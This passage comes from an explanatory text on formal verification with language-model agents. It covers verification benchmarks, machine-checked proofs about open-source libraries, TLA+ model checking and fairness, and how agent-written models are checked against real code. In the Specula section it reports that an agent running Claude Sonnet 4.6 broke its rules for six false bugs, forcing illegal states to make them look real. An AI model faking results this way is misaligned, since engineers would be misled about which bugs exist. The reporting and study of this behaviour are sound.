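GPT-5.5 has results at every level of difficulty, which makes it useful for comparison. In single attempts, it restored the hints in about 54% of DafnyBench programs and produced code and proof for 11.6% of the contest problems that came with a specification. When it also had to write the specification, it solved 5.51% of VeriContest's LeetCode problems. The three benchmarks differ in problems and grading, so these rates are only roughly comparable. The decline is still expected, because an end-to-end attempt fails if any part fails. For example, a language model that got each of three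 parts right 37% of the time, independently, would complete only about 5% of its tasks.

DafnyBench removes most of these chances to fail. It supplies the code and specification, and a proof certainly exists because the benchmark was built from programs that Dafny had accepted. The 96% figure also combines results from several language models, so a program counts as solved if any one of them solved it. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a plain request will produce verified code.

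Writing the specification is not always the step that fails. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested the coding agent Claude Code on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 short programming exercises. They judged its specifications valid for 98.8% of the problems. CLEVER's own scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version, accepted 81.3%. Both rates are for the same agent on the same problems, so the 17.5-point gap comes from the choice of grader alone.

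Larger applications have no reference version to compare with. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, contrasts them with mathematics, where OpenAI's technology solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than a week in September 2026. A famous conjecture already has a precise statement, whereas someone must first write down how an application should behave, and its designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

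### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

One way around this difficulty is to prove a simple property that nearly every program should have. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes such a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for continually fuzzing open-source software.

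Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has fuzz tests. A typical one is a short program that takes a string of bytes, passes it to the library, for example as an image to decode, and exits. The fuzzer runs it repeatedly with different bytes. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specifications require the program to exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB, not just the inputs the fuzzer tried. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where the tests call into the libraries.

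This result is bounded because it covers only inputs below 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not try them all.

The proofs cover the compiled RISC-V program, not the source code. This makes them longer, because a compiled program contains only elementary operations on registers and memory. But it removes the compiler from the trusted base, because any memory error the compiler introduced would be in the code being verified. Nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification, either. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or more than thirty lines per instruction.

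No person could review that much text, but the proof assistant Rocq, which checks every step, as Lean does, confirmed that the proofs establish their specifications. People still have to examine the specifications and the formal description of the processor and operating system, both of which are far shorter.

Some of the claims turned out to be false, and the attempt to prove them exposed the reason. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of them for years. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several:

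- a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory,
- a fault in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory,
- a read outside the permitted range that depends on the order of operations on file descriptors, the numbers by which a program refers to its open files,
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML, and
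- a logic error that allowed a program to get around a restriction on loading files.

Fuzzing had not been enough to find the fault in the image decoder. Fuzzers favor small inputs because they run faster, so they would hardly ever produce a file large enough to trigger the fault. A proof has to cover every possible file, including the large ones. Claude also repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions.

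Anthropic does not claim that the libraries are now free of bugs. The proofs cover single-threaded programs that include all their libraries in one file, on a formal model of RISC-V and Linux. They do not cover faults caused by multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or misbehaving hardware. The same source code compiled for an Intel or Arm processor is a different sequence of instructions and would need its own proof. An application may also call a library in ways that the library's fuzz tests never do.

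The property is weak, since an XML reader that rejected every document without crashing would satisfy it. For one piece of code, Claude proved a stronger property. It showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format. This proof rules out wrong results as well as crashes, to the extent that the formal version of RFC 1950 matches the original text.

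In *Formalizing CPython* (November 2026), Andrews and Zhang report that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote Lean copies of functions from CPython, the standard implementation of Python. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proofs, and a second agent reviewed the result. By the time of the report, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The work produced 18,898 theorems and lemmas and 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concerned faults that could crash Python or corrupt memory. Unlike the proofs about RISC-V code, these proofs are about the Lean copies, so they apply to the real program only as far as the copies match it.

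People wrote most of the code in both projects, much of it long before language models could program. The results therefore show that agents can now prove properties of large, real codebases, which the 2025 benchmarks gave little reason to expect so soon. They don't show how good agent-written code is. They also can't be compared with the benchmarks' success rates, because they count finished proofs but not failed attempts.

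In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote one program itself, a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python. Claude then used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. OpenNET reports that the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the interpreter and CPython, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 programs that gave different results all involved known edge cases. Since the proof had passed, the differences must come from the formal description of Python or from something else outside the proof.

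## What does exhaustive model checking establish?

A model checker begins at the system's starting states and follows every step the model allows, whereas an SMT query may cover only a single step. A model checker needs no inductive invariant, and it can check liveness as well as safety. However, an exhaustive search finishes only if the model has finitely many reachable states, and few enough to search.

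### Breadth-first search

TLC is the most widely used model checker for TLA+. Engineers had already used it to find errors in the protocol that keeps the caches of a Compaq multiprocessor consistent when Yu, Manolios and Lamport presented it in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (1999). According to Helwer's *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (2024), the user has to write the variables, their starting values, the actions that change them, and the invariants. With Stateright, a Rust library, the user writes much the same things as Rust functions.

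Both tools can then search the states as follows:

1. Put the starting states in a queue and in a table of visited states.
2. Take the oldest state from the queue and compute every state that one step can lead to.
3. Check the invariants in each of these states. Add the ones that are not yet in the table to both the table and the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty or a state violates an invariant.

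TLC also records the state that each new state came from, as *TLC Model Checker* describes, so it can trace a violation back to the start and print the whole run. The queue handles every state four steps from the start before any state five steps away, so the first violation TLC reaches gives the shortest possible counterexample. Stateright guarantees this only when the search uses a single thread. It also offers depth-first search, which needs far less memory but may return a longer run.

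In the first version of the leased job, where a worker's own flag is enough to commit, the search starts from a single state. One step leads to two new states, because either worker can acquire the lease. The worker can then commit, or the lease can expire and leave the worker's belief true. This adds three states, not four, because a commit by A and a commit by B lead to the same state. The third step adds two states and the fourth adds three. In all eleven states found so far, done is at most 1. The fifth step leads to a twelfth, in which done is 2:

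| Step | Owner | Done | A's belief | B's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | false | false |
| A acquires | A | 0 | true | false |
| The lease expires | none | 0 | true | false |
| B acquires | B | 0 | true | true |
| B commits | none | 1 | true | false |
| A commits | none | 2 | false | false |

Three other runs are equally short. They swap the two workers, the order of the commits, or both, and the tool reports whichever of the four it finds first. An SMT query with five copies of Step finds the same runs, but unlike breadth-first search, it requires someone to choose the number of copies.

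In the repaired version, where only the current owner can commit, the search ends with four states:

| Owner | Done | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | A acquires, B acquires |
| A | 0 | The lease expires, A commits |
| B | 0 | The lease expires, B commits |
| none | 1 | None |

The value of done is at most 1 in all four reachable states, which proves the safety property for two workers. The state that caused the SMT solver's misleading result, with A as the owner and done = 1, is not among them because no run reaches it.

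No step is possible in the last state. TLC normally reports such a state as a deadlock, since a system that cannot continue often has a bug. Here the job is meant to end in that state, so the user has to turn off the deadlock check or add a step that leaves the finished job unchanged.

### Loops and fairness

The repaired system can reach done = 1, but some of its runs never do. To find such runs, a model checker looks for a lasso, a finite path that ends in a loop. If a model has finitely many states, every infinite run must revisit a state, so searching for lassos is enough.

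The job can stay unfinished in the simplest way if nothing happens at all. TLA+ allows "stuttering", in which a step leaves every variable unchanged, and a run may stutter forever. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties* points out that stuttering cannot break an invariant, because it never produces a new state, but it can break a liveness property, which people who have checked only invariants may not expect. Phoenix's *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration* presents a TLA+ model of a program that delegates tasks to agents, and the property that the program always terminates. This property is false because the model, as written, allows the program to stay in its planning state forever.

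Even if the system never stops taking steps, the repaired version can still alternate between acquire and expire forever, with A losing the lease each time before it commits. Real protocols can have similar loops. Vanlightly (2023), in *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 2)*, describes a simple protocol that servers use to tell one another which of them are alive. In one version, the servers could disagree forever about whether one of them was dead. Vanlightly removed the loop by making "dead" override "alive", but then a server wrongly declared dead could never correct the mistake.

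To rule out unrealistic runs, the user adds fairness assumptions. In TLA+, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so ◇□ means "always, from some point on" and □◇ means "infinitely often". Wayne, in *Weak and Strong Fairness*, gives definitions that amount to the following:

- Weak fairness: if a step is always possible from some point on, it happens infinitely often. In symbols, ◇□(S is possible) ⇒ □◇(S happens).
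- Strong fairness: if a step is possible infinitely often, it happens infinitely often. In symbols, □◇(S is possible) ⇒ □◇(S happens).

Strong fairness implies weak fairness, since a step that is always possible from some point on is also possible infinitely often.

Weak fairness on Commit doesn't rule out the loop. A can commit while it owns the lease, but the commit becomes impossible again each time the lease expires. Since the commit never stays possible indefinitely, weak fairness doesn't require it to happen. Wayne's example of a job that fails and retries forever has the same structure.

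Two assumptions together are enough: weak fairness on "some worker acquires the lease", and strong fairness on each worker's Commit. To see why, suppose that done stays 0 forever. There are two cases:

- From some point on, nobody owns the lease. An acquisition is then always possible, so by weak fairness some worker acquires the lease. This contradicts the assumption that nobody owns it.
- Otherwise, some worker owns the lease infinitely often. Since there are only two workers, at least one of them, w, owns it infinitely often. Then w's commit is possible infinitely often, so by strong fairness w commits. This contradicts the assumption that done stays 0.

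Every fair run therefore reaches done = 1. The argument works for any fixed number of workers. It fails if new workers keep arriving and each gets the lease only once, because then no single worker's commit is possible infinitely often.

### What the fairness assumptions say about the world

Strong fairness on Commit assumes that a worker which keeps getting the lease sometimes finishes in time. This is plausible if the job usually takes two seconds and the lease lasts ten. If the job always takes ten seconds and the lease lasts two, as in the AWS example, every attempt fails and the assumption is false. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to that system.

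Engineers can't assume that a system is strongly fair. Van Glabbeek and Höfner (2019) write that ordinary implementations tend not to be fair, although they almost always meet the weaker requirement that the system keeps making progress. Wayne notes that Microsoft's thread scheduler isn't strongly fair. It makes it nearly certain that every thread will progress, but doesn't guarantee it. Giving up that guarantee avoids a performance problem in which threads queue up behind a lock.

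The proof also doesn't show that expiry is useful. It would still succeed without the Expire step, because the fairness assumption on Commit guarantees that a worker that holds the lease forever will commit. But expiry is meant to rescue the job when a worker crashes. To test this, the model needs a Crash step, after which a worker can neither acquire the lease nor commit. TLC would then find a run in which A acquires the lease and crashes, and the lease never expires. Adding weak fairness on Expire excludes this run, and the job gets done as long as at least one worker never crashes.

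A fairness assumption that is too strong can hide a bug. In Lamport's example, two processes take turns using a resource. Each process sets a flag and then waits for the other's flag to clear. If both set their flags before either checks, they wait forever. Suppose the assumption is that any process able to take a step eventually takes one, even if the other process makes that step impossible in the meantime. This excludes every run that leads to the deadlock, so the liveness check passes even though the algorithm can get stuck. Lamport therefore requires that a fairness assumption rule out only infinite runs, so that whatever the system has done so far, it can still continue in a way that satisfies the assumption.

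The model checker Stateright lets users declare that a condition "eventually" holds, but according to its documentation, the check ignores paths that end in a cycle. It would therefore report no counterexample for the repaired lease, even though the lease can be acquired and expire endlessly. A test in Stateright's suite, whose name begins with "fixme", covers this fault and shows that the checker can also miss a violation without a loop if the violating run passes through a state that the search has already visited by another route. A gate that relies on Stateright for liveness can thus pass a design that never finishes its work.

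### State explosion

The number of states usually grows much faster than the system. If each node in a network has ten local states, three nodes have up to 10^3 combinations and five have up to 10^5. If at most one message can also be in transit from each node to each other node, three nodes have six such connections, which multiply the total by 2^6 to give 64,000. Five nodes have twenty connections, which bring the total to about 10^11. Some of these combinations may be unreachable, but storing a 64-bit code for each would take more than 800 gigabytes.

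The number of reachable states in the first version of the lease grows in the same way because each worker has its own flag. With n workers there are (n + 1) × 2^n states, which is 12 for two workers, 11,264 for ten and about 22 million for twenty. The repaired version has only n + 2 states, or 22 for twenty workers, because no step uses the flags. Leaving out variables that don't affect the property is often the best way to make a search feasible.

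Symmetry reduction can also help. Vanlightly explains in *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+* (2024) that if servers are interchangeable, states that differ only in the servers' names can count as one. In the lease, "A owns it" and "B owns it" become "some worker owns it". With twenty workers, this reduces the first version from 22 million states to 251. The reduction is valid only if the model and its properties treat all the workers alike, so it would be wrong if, for example, A had priority.

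TLC users should not combine symmetry reduction with liveness checks. *Model Values and Symmetry*, in the TLA+ tools manual, warns that TLC can then miss errors or report errors that don't exist. In the lease, strong fairness depends on which worker keeps getting the job, and the merged states no longer contain that information. Liveness checks also take TLC much longer than safety checks. Learn TLA+ says users typically check safety on a larger model and liveness on a smaller one, so the two properties may have passed on models of different sizes.

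Some models have infinitely many states. The token recommended in etcd's documentation can cause this if its number goes up every time a worker acquires the lease. The usual remedy is a bound, such as ignoring states in which the number exceeds five, but this can hide a liveness violation. Because the number never repeats, acquiring and expiring no longer returns the system to an earlier state, so there is no loop to find. The search stops at five, but another acquisition is still possible there, so a run that stayed there forever would violate weak fairness and the checker discards it. The check then passes even with only weak fairness on Commit, although the real design can go on acquiring and expiring forever. Wayne describes liveness violations that pass through new states forever as extremely difficult to check, and most automatic tools focus on lassos.

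### Symbolic model checking

A symbolic model checker uses formulas to represent many states at once instead of visiting them one by one. For example, the formula "done = 0 and somebody owns the lease" covers twenty states when there are twenty workers. *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* introduced Apalache, which translates the steps of a TLA+ model into constraints for an SMT solver. In tests, Apalache was faster than TLC on examples with large state spaces. The user must still choose fixed values for the model's parameters, such as the number of workers.

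Symbolic tools can check liveness too. The algorithm in *Avoiding the Shoals* checks claims that a condition eventually becomes true and stays true. The claim that the job eventually gets done has this form in the repaired lease, because done never goes back to 0. The algorithm looks for runs in which the condition keeps failing, and uses repeated safety checks to rule them out. Each successful check also produces an inductive invariant, which narrows the remaining search.

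Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, reports that processor designers found visiting states one by one laughable, because symbolic tools can handle far larger models. Helwer says software engineers still do it because they can understand how it works. If a search takes too long, they can estimate the number of states and simplify the model. Symbolic tools are harder to understand, and a small change to a formula can make them time out, as happens with SMT queries.

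### What "exhaustive" means

When a search finishes without finding an error, the property holds for every reachable state of this model at this size. A liveness property holds for every run that satisfies the stated fairness assumptions. The result can depend on the model's size. With only one worker, the first version of the lease has four reachable states, and done never exceeds 1. An exhaustive check of that model alone would miss the failure that occurs with two workers.

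The result also depends on which actions the model treats as a single step. In an example from Antithesis (2026), a company that sells deterministic simulation testing, two threads each check whether a counter is zero and, if so, increase it. The program ran 100,000 times without a failure. TLC also found no error when the model treated the check and the increase as one step. When the model treated them as separate steps, TLC found that both threads can read zero before either increases the counter. The real program had the same bug, which appeared only eight times in another six million runs.

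Splitting Commit has the same effect on the repaired lease. Suppose a worker checks that it is the owner and then increases the count in a separate step. A acquires the lease and passes the check, but then the lease expires, and B acquires it and also passes the check. Both workers then increase the count, so the job is committed twice. An exhaustive search of the four-state model cannot reveal this, because that model treats the check and the increase as one step.

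Some properties depend on settings that are easy to overlook. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) used a language model to translate TLA+ descriptions into Verus, where a proof need not be limited to one model size. Of 16,459 pairs of a description and a property, the pipeline classified 2,851 (17%) as unprovable. The most common problem was a property that relied on an unstated assumption, which could come from TLC's configuration file or the way TLC explores states. The 17% is only approximate, because the pipeline couldn't reliably distinguish false properties from true ones that were hard to prove.

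The search also has a small chance of skipping a state. To save memory, TLC and Stateright identify visited states by short codes called fingerprints. If two states have the same fingerprint, the tool treats the second as already visited and never explores what follows from it. For random 64-bit fingerprints, the chance of at least one collision is about 1 in 37 million for a million states, but nearly 3% for a billion. TLC prints an estimate of this probability with its results, as the mailing-list thread *Fingerprint collision probability?* (2019) discusses.

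### Language models and liveness properties

People who use language models to write TLA+ often find them weakest at liveness. In the March 2026 newsletter *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a TLA+ consultant describes working with a client to get Claude to write a good liveness property, or one about how the state changes from step to step. Even with explicit instructions, Claude kept producing simple invariants. The consultant didn't know whether the cause was a lack of training examples or the difficulty of the subject, and added that the article might be out of date within months.

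In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave four language models from 2025 the code of eleven real systems and asked for TLA+ models of them. TLC checked the generated models against properties supplied by the benchmark. The models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties.

Cheng and colleagues examined the liveness violations for two of the systems. In a simple lock, 68 of 70 violations came from fairness assumptions that were too broad (42), too narrow (20) or missing (6). Weak fairness on the whole system, for example, is too broad because it requires only that some step keep happening. The lease could satisfy that by being acquired and expiring forever. In a larger system, an implementation of the Raft protocol, most violations came from errors in the steps themselves, which blocked progress before fairness became relevant.

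*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, a 2026 SIGOPS article by the team behind SysMoBench, reports that newer language models still satisfied only about 41% of the benchmark's properties on average. Gemini 3.1 did best, at 81%. These scores combine safety and liveness, so they don't show whether the gap between the two has narrowed. Specula, the team's own agent specialized for TLA+, achieved full scores.

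Proving liveness properties is also harder for most language models, but no longer for the best ones. Strelbytska and colleagues gave eleven language models forty properties to prove in Verus, ten of each of four kinds. Each model had three tries per property and could revise each try using the verifier's error messages. In one version of the tasks, the models together solved 58 of 110 liveness tasks, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other kinds. The liveness tasks weren't longer than the safety tasks, so length doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.6-terra proved all ten safety properties but only four of the liveness properties. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro proved all forty. The properties were already written, so these results don't show whether the models could have come up with them.

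## Does a model written by an agent describe the real system?

The SysMoBench team once asked Claude for a TLA+ model of etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps a log identical on several servers. The result passed the syntax check, ran in the model checker TLC and looked polished. But according to the team's SIGOPS article, it was essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with etcd. TLC could have searched every state of that model without examining anything that etcd does differently from the paper.

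Language models have been trained on nearly every TLA+ example online, so asking one for a model of Raft may test only its memory. SysMoBench was built to measure whether language models can model a particular program.

### Eleven systems and four phases

Four of the benchmark's eleven systems are small components of the operating system Asterinas, such as a spinlock (a lock that waiting threads keep trying to take). Four are parts of larger distributed systems: the Raft implementations for etcd and Redis, a replication protocol from the data store Xline, and leader election in the coordination service ZooKeeper. The other three are programs generated by PGo, a compiler that turns specifications into Go code. The source code ranges from 175 lines for a PGo queue to 5,360 for ZooKeeper's leader election.

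Each task lists the steps the model must include and the details it should leave out. In a review of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, Murat Demirbas points out that deciding what to leave out is the hardest skill in TLA+, and that these instructions largely make that decision for the language model.

The benchmark scores each model in four phases:

1. Syntax: a parser checks whether the model is valid TLA+.
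2. Execution: TLC runs the model, and the score is the share of its actions that run without errors.
3. Conformance: TLC compares the model with recordings of the real code, and the score reflects how many of the code's actions match.
4. Invariants: TLC tests the model against safety and liveness properties supplied by the benchmark, and the score is the share that hold.

The names in a generated model often differ from those in the code, so another language model matches them before the conformance phase. Demirbas finds this phase contentious, partly because one step in a model may correspond to several in the code, and also asks whether the score favors line-by-line translation over good abstraction. To test the scoring, Cheng and colleagues took correct models of the spinlock and etcd's Raft and made ten variants with different names and levels of detail. The correct models received full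 scores, which suggests that differences in names don't distort the scoring, but the test covered only two of the eleven systems.

The paper's original results came from language models of mid-2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Given etcd's Raft code and the task instructions, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a model with valid syntax, and its conformance score was below 8%. A second method, which translated the code statement by statement, raised conformance to 15%, and the resulting model satisfied 92% of the invariants. A model can therefore have nearly all the expected properties while matching few of the code's actions, so passing a model check is poor evidence that the model describes the code.

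By May 2026, the eleven language models in the SIGOPS article scored near 100% on syntax and between 30% and 92% on execution. They averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants, where the weakest language model scored 16%. Nearly all of them did well on the simple locks. On complex systems such as etcd, some of the generated models did not run at all, and those that did scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants.

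### Two errors in a model of ZooKeeper

Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper's leader election contains one error that can cause false alarms and another that can hide bugs.

In the real code, each server keeps a table of the votes it has received, with one entry for each other server. When a server votes again in a new round, its new vote overwrites the old one. Claude's model instead adds every vote to a growing set:

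recvVotes′ = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}

Many formal methods textbooks use models that keep a server's old vote after it switches candidates. In a simplified election with three servers, server 1 votes for A, server 3 votes for B, and server 2 votes for A but later switches to B. The code counts one vote for A and two for B. The model also counts server 2's old vote, giving each candidate two votes. A check that at most one candidate has a majority would then fail, although the code cannot reach this state. An engineer might spend hours looking for a nonexistent bug, and an agent might change code that was already correct.

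The other error concerns the numbers that ZooKeeper gives to election rounds. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the code first moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message. Claude's model fuses these two steps into one, with this condition:

m.electionEpoch ≤ logicalClock[s]

This lets a server process a message only if the message's round is no later than its own. A server in round 1 can never process a message from round 2, although real servers do so routinely. If the real code mishandled votes while catching up, TLC would never reach the faulty state, and the safety check would pass. A liveness check could instead report a stall that the real system doesn't have, because servers that cannot catch up may never elect a leader.

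### Transition validation

The SysMoBench team looks for such errors with a method it calls transition validation. The team adds logging to the real system, runs the code, and cuts the recording into short windows, each containing the state before an action, the action's name and the state after it. For each window separately, TLC checks whether the model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second. This gives a pass rate for every action and shows which recorded steps the model cannot reproduce.

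This test catches both ZooKeeper errors if the recording contains the events that expose them. After server 2 changes its vote, the recorded state contains only the new vote, but the model's action always keeps the old one too. When a server catches up with a later round, the model doesn't allow the action at all.

The method cannot evaluate code that didn't run. In one test of a lock from Asterinas, an action called AcquireUpReadLock had no windows because the recorded run never used that function. This gap is easy to notice, but it is harder to notice when an action occurred many times but never in the circumstances that matter.

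In the leased job example, suppose the real code is the first version, which lets a worker commit based only on its own flag, but an agent writes the repaired model because experts recommend that design. In the recorded runs, leases expire only because workers crash, and those workers never come back, so every recorded commit comes from the current owner. Acquire, Expire and Commit all pass in every window, and TLC then proves that the model never commits the job twice, even though the real code still can. Only a recording of a worker that stalls, loses its lease and then commits would reveal the difference.

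Recordings also simplify the state. The team represents a Raft log by its length and the term (election period) of its last entry, which isn't enough to check an action that depends on an entry in the middle. For now, the team relaxes these checks by hand.

More recordings don't help when a model allows behavior that the code cannot produce. Suppose the agent makes the opposite mistake and models the first version of the lease when the code follows the repaired design. That model allows everything the code does, so transition validation will always pass. But TLC will report a double commit that cannot happen in the code.

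### How Specula repairs its models

Specula, the specialized agent that scored full marks on SysMoBench, tests for both kinds of mismatch. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) also applied the benchmark's scoring to five other systems, including MongoDB. With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula again scored 100% on conformance. The coding agent Claude Code, using the same language model, scored 70% on its own and 75% with standard TLA+ tools. The agent's method therefore makes a large difference, but so does the language model, since Specula scored only 51% with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

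Specula's agents read the code, write a model, add logging and compare the model with recorded runs. If the comparison fails, an agent repairs the model, and the easiest repair is often to make it allow more behaviors. For example, when modeling how a server in Kudu's Raft code updates its copy of the leader's log, an agent made the server always overwrite the end of its log with the contents of the leader's message. This matched the recordings, but it let a delayed message delete committed entries. The model checker TLC exposed the error by showing that two servers could disagree about what they had committed. The correct repair deletes entries only if they conflict with the leader's.

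A violation found by TLC can also mean that the property is wrong. A textbook property of Raft requires committed entries to be in durable storage. MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed once most servers have it in memory, so checking the textbook property would produce a false alarm. Specula found this exception in the history of MongoDB's code and used a weaker property.

When the model and the property both seem right, an agent tries to reproduce the violation in the real code. It writes a test that forces events into the order TLC found, for example by adding delays. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs. Another 48.8% were false alarms that led to corrections in the model or the property, even though the models had already matched the recordings.

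An agent can also cheat when it tries to reproduce a bug. Specula's instructions forbid the agent from putting the system directly into an illegal state. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage, and the agent broke this rule for six of them to make them look real. Cheng and colleagues saw no such violations with Opus 4.8.

Specula has found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. The team reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68. One was in libgomp, the GCC compiler's library for running a program on several threads. A thread could wake up and go back to sleep with work still waiting, which left all the threads stuck. The bug had been there for at least five years and appears only when events happen in a particular order.

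Specula's models don't prove properties of the code, even with full conformance scores and hundreds of bugs found. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model may differ from the implementation in ways they did not catch. Specula usually searches only up to a set depth and then samples longer runs at random. It also checks little about whether the system makes progress, since 99.1% of the invariants it wrote were safety properties.

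### Finding bugs is easier than proving their absence

Tolmach and Klaus discuss a result from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. In a couple of short prompts, Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. This led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of events. Some people took this as evidence that verification now requires only a prompt, while others objected that nobody knew what the proofs were about.

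Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider this an excellent way to find them. But the formal version is Claude's interpretation of the code, so it might omit an error path or assume two calls never overlap, and every proof about it would still pass. The 16 fixes therefore don't show that the rest of the SDK is correct.

A bug report is easier to trust than a proof of correctness because people can check it without trusting the model. If a model suggests that a job can be committed twice, an engineer can try to reproduce this in the real program, but no single run can confirm that it never happens. An inaccurate model can therefore still be useful for finding bugs.

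Writing a model can reveal bugs before any checker runs. Specula's agents found about a fifth of their 249 bugs while reading and modeling the code. Models can also be written in languages other than TLA+. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, an agent based on OpenAI's Codex wrote executable specifications in C for pKVM, the Android component that isolates virtual machines from one another. The agent found four previously unknown bugs, including some that could leak or corrupt memory.

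Even a model based only on recorded runs can be enough to find a reported bug. In the SysMoBench paper, agents that saw recordings but no source code failed to produce models that TLC could run. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant (2026)* describes a later tool that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool wrote a model and an invariant from recordings of a small etcd program, and TLC found a counterexample that matched an open etcd bug report. The report was filed after the language model's training cutoff, so the language model could not have remembered it.

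### Ways to connect a model to the code

An implementation refines a model if everything the implementation can do is also possible in the model, once each state of the code has been matched with a state of the model. Every safety property of the model then holds for the code too. The model may allow more than the code does, at the cost of false alarms. The following methods look for mismatches in different directions:

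| Method | Can find behavior missing from the model | Can find extra behavior in the model | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking recorded runs | Yes | No | Recorded runs |
| Tests generated from the model | Sometimes | Yes | Runs tried in the code |
| Differential fuzzing | Yes | Yes | Inputs tried |
| Refinement proof | Yes | No | All runs |

Tests generated from a model work in the opposite direction from recordings. A tool chooses a run that the model allows and tries to make the code follow it. For the lease, B might commit and then A. If the code rejects A's commit, the model allows a run that the code does not. The test can also reveal behavior missing from the model if the code does something along the way that the model doesn't include.

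Differential fuzzing runs the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend it as a low-effort check for any model that can run as a program. It suits code whose input determines its output, such as the CPython functions that agents copied into Lean. It is harder to use on multithreaded code, because two correct runs can give different results if the threads run in a different order.

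A refinement proof covers every run of the code. Suppose the repaired lease is the model, and the code commits in two operations, first reading the owner, then increasing the count and clearing the owner. The proof can match the first operation with no change in the model, and the second with the model's Commit step. The model allows Commit only if the worker still owns the lease, so the proof must show that the worker owns it whenever the code performs the second operation. If a database transaction prevents the lease from expiring between the two operations, the proof succeeds, and the code, like the model, never commits the job twice. Without the transaction, another worker can take over the lease between the two operations, so the proof fails at the second operation, where the bug is.

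This argument shows only that the model's safety properties hold for the code. Code that stopped forever after reading the owner would still refine the model, since the model also allows its state to stay unchanged forever. To show that the liveness property holds for the code, the proof must also show that the code satisfies the model's fairness assumptions.

Refinement proofs have traditionally taken a lot of effort. The seL4 proof covers about 8,700 lines of C, and Tolmach and Klaus note that it took experts years of work on the specification. Agents could now do much of the proving, but someone still has to decide how the code's states correspond to the model's.

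A translator can instead generate the model from the code by applying fixed rules based on a formal definition of the programming language, and engineers can prove each rule correct. Correcting a wrong rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas correcting an agent's translation fixes only that one. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a Google project that uses the tool Aeneas to verify Rust code in Lean, including "unsafe" code, where Rust's compiler doesn't guarantee memory safety. Developers write specifications in the code's comments. For some unsafe operations, the tool treats the stated behavior as an axiom, so those descriptions can still be wrong.

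Anthropic's proofs about compiled code use one formal description of the processor and operating system for all 123 libraries, so no library needs a separate model.

Engineers can also start from the specification. PGo compiles it into a Go program, and a system called Temper runs the specification directly. Engineers then have no separately written program to compare with the specification, but a bug in the compiler or in the software that runs the specification can still make the system behave differently from what it specifies.

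## What does deterministic simulation with injected faults show?

Deterministic simulation runs the real code, so its results don't depend on whether a model of the code is accurate. But it covers only the runs that engineers carry out, whereas a model checker covers every run of its model. Engineers mostly use simulation on distributed systems, where a failure can depend on the exact order of events across several machines. An ordinary test might trigger such a failure once and never again, so engineers can't study it or tell whether a fix has worked.

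### How a seed determines a run

Two runs of a program with the same input can differ. Messages may arrive in a different order, the disk may take longer, the operating system may switch threads at a different moment, and the clock and the random numbers will almost certainly differ. A simulator replaces all of these with its own versions, which take their values from a single pseudorandom number generator. The generator's output looks random but depends entirely on its starting value, the seed.

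A typical simulator works as follows:

1. From the seed, it generates a setup, such as the number of machines, the requests that clients will send and how often each kind of fault will occur.
2. It keeps a list of future events, such as "a message reaches worker B at 4.1 seconds", and takes the earliest one. If two events are due at the same time, the generator settles their order.
3. It sets the simulated clock to the time of that event and runs the code that handles it until the code has to wait for something.
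4. When the code sends a message, writes to disk or sets a timer, the simulator adds the outcome to the list. The generator determines how long this takes and whether a fault occurs. The message might get lost, the disk might store the wrong data, or the machine might crash.
5. It checks the invariants after each event. At the end, it checks properties of the whole run, for example that every write the system acknowledged is still there.

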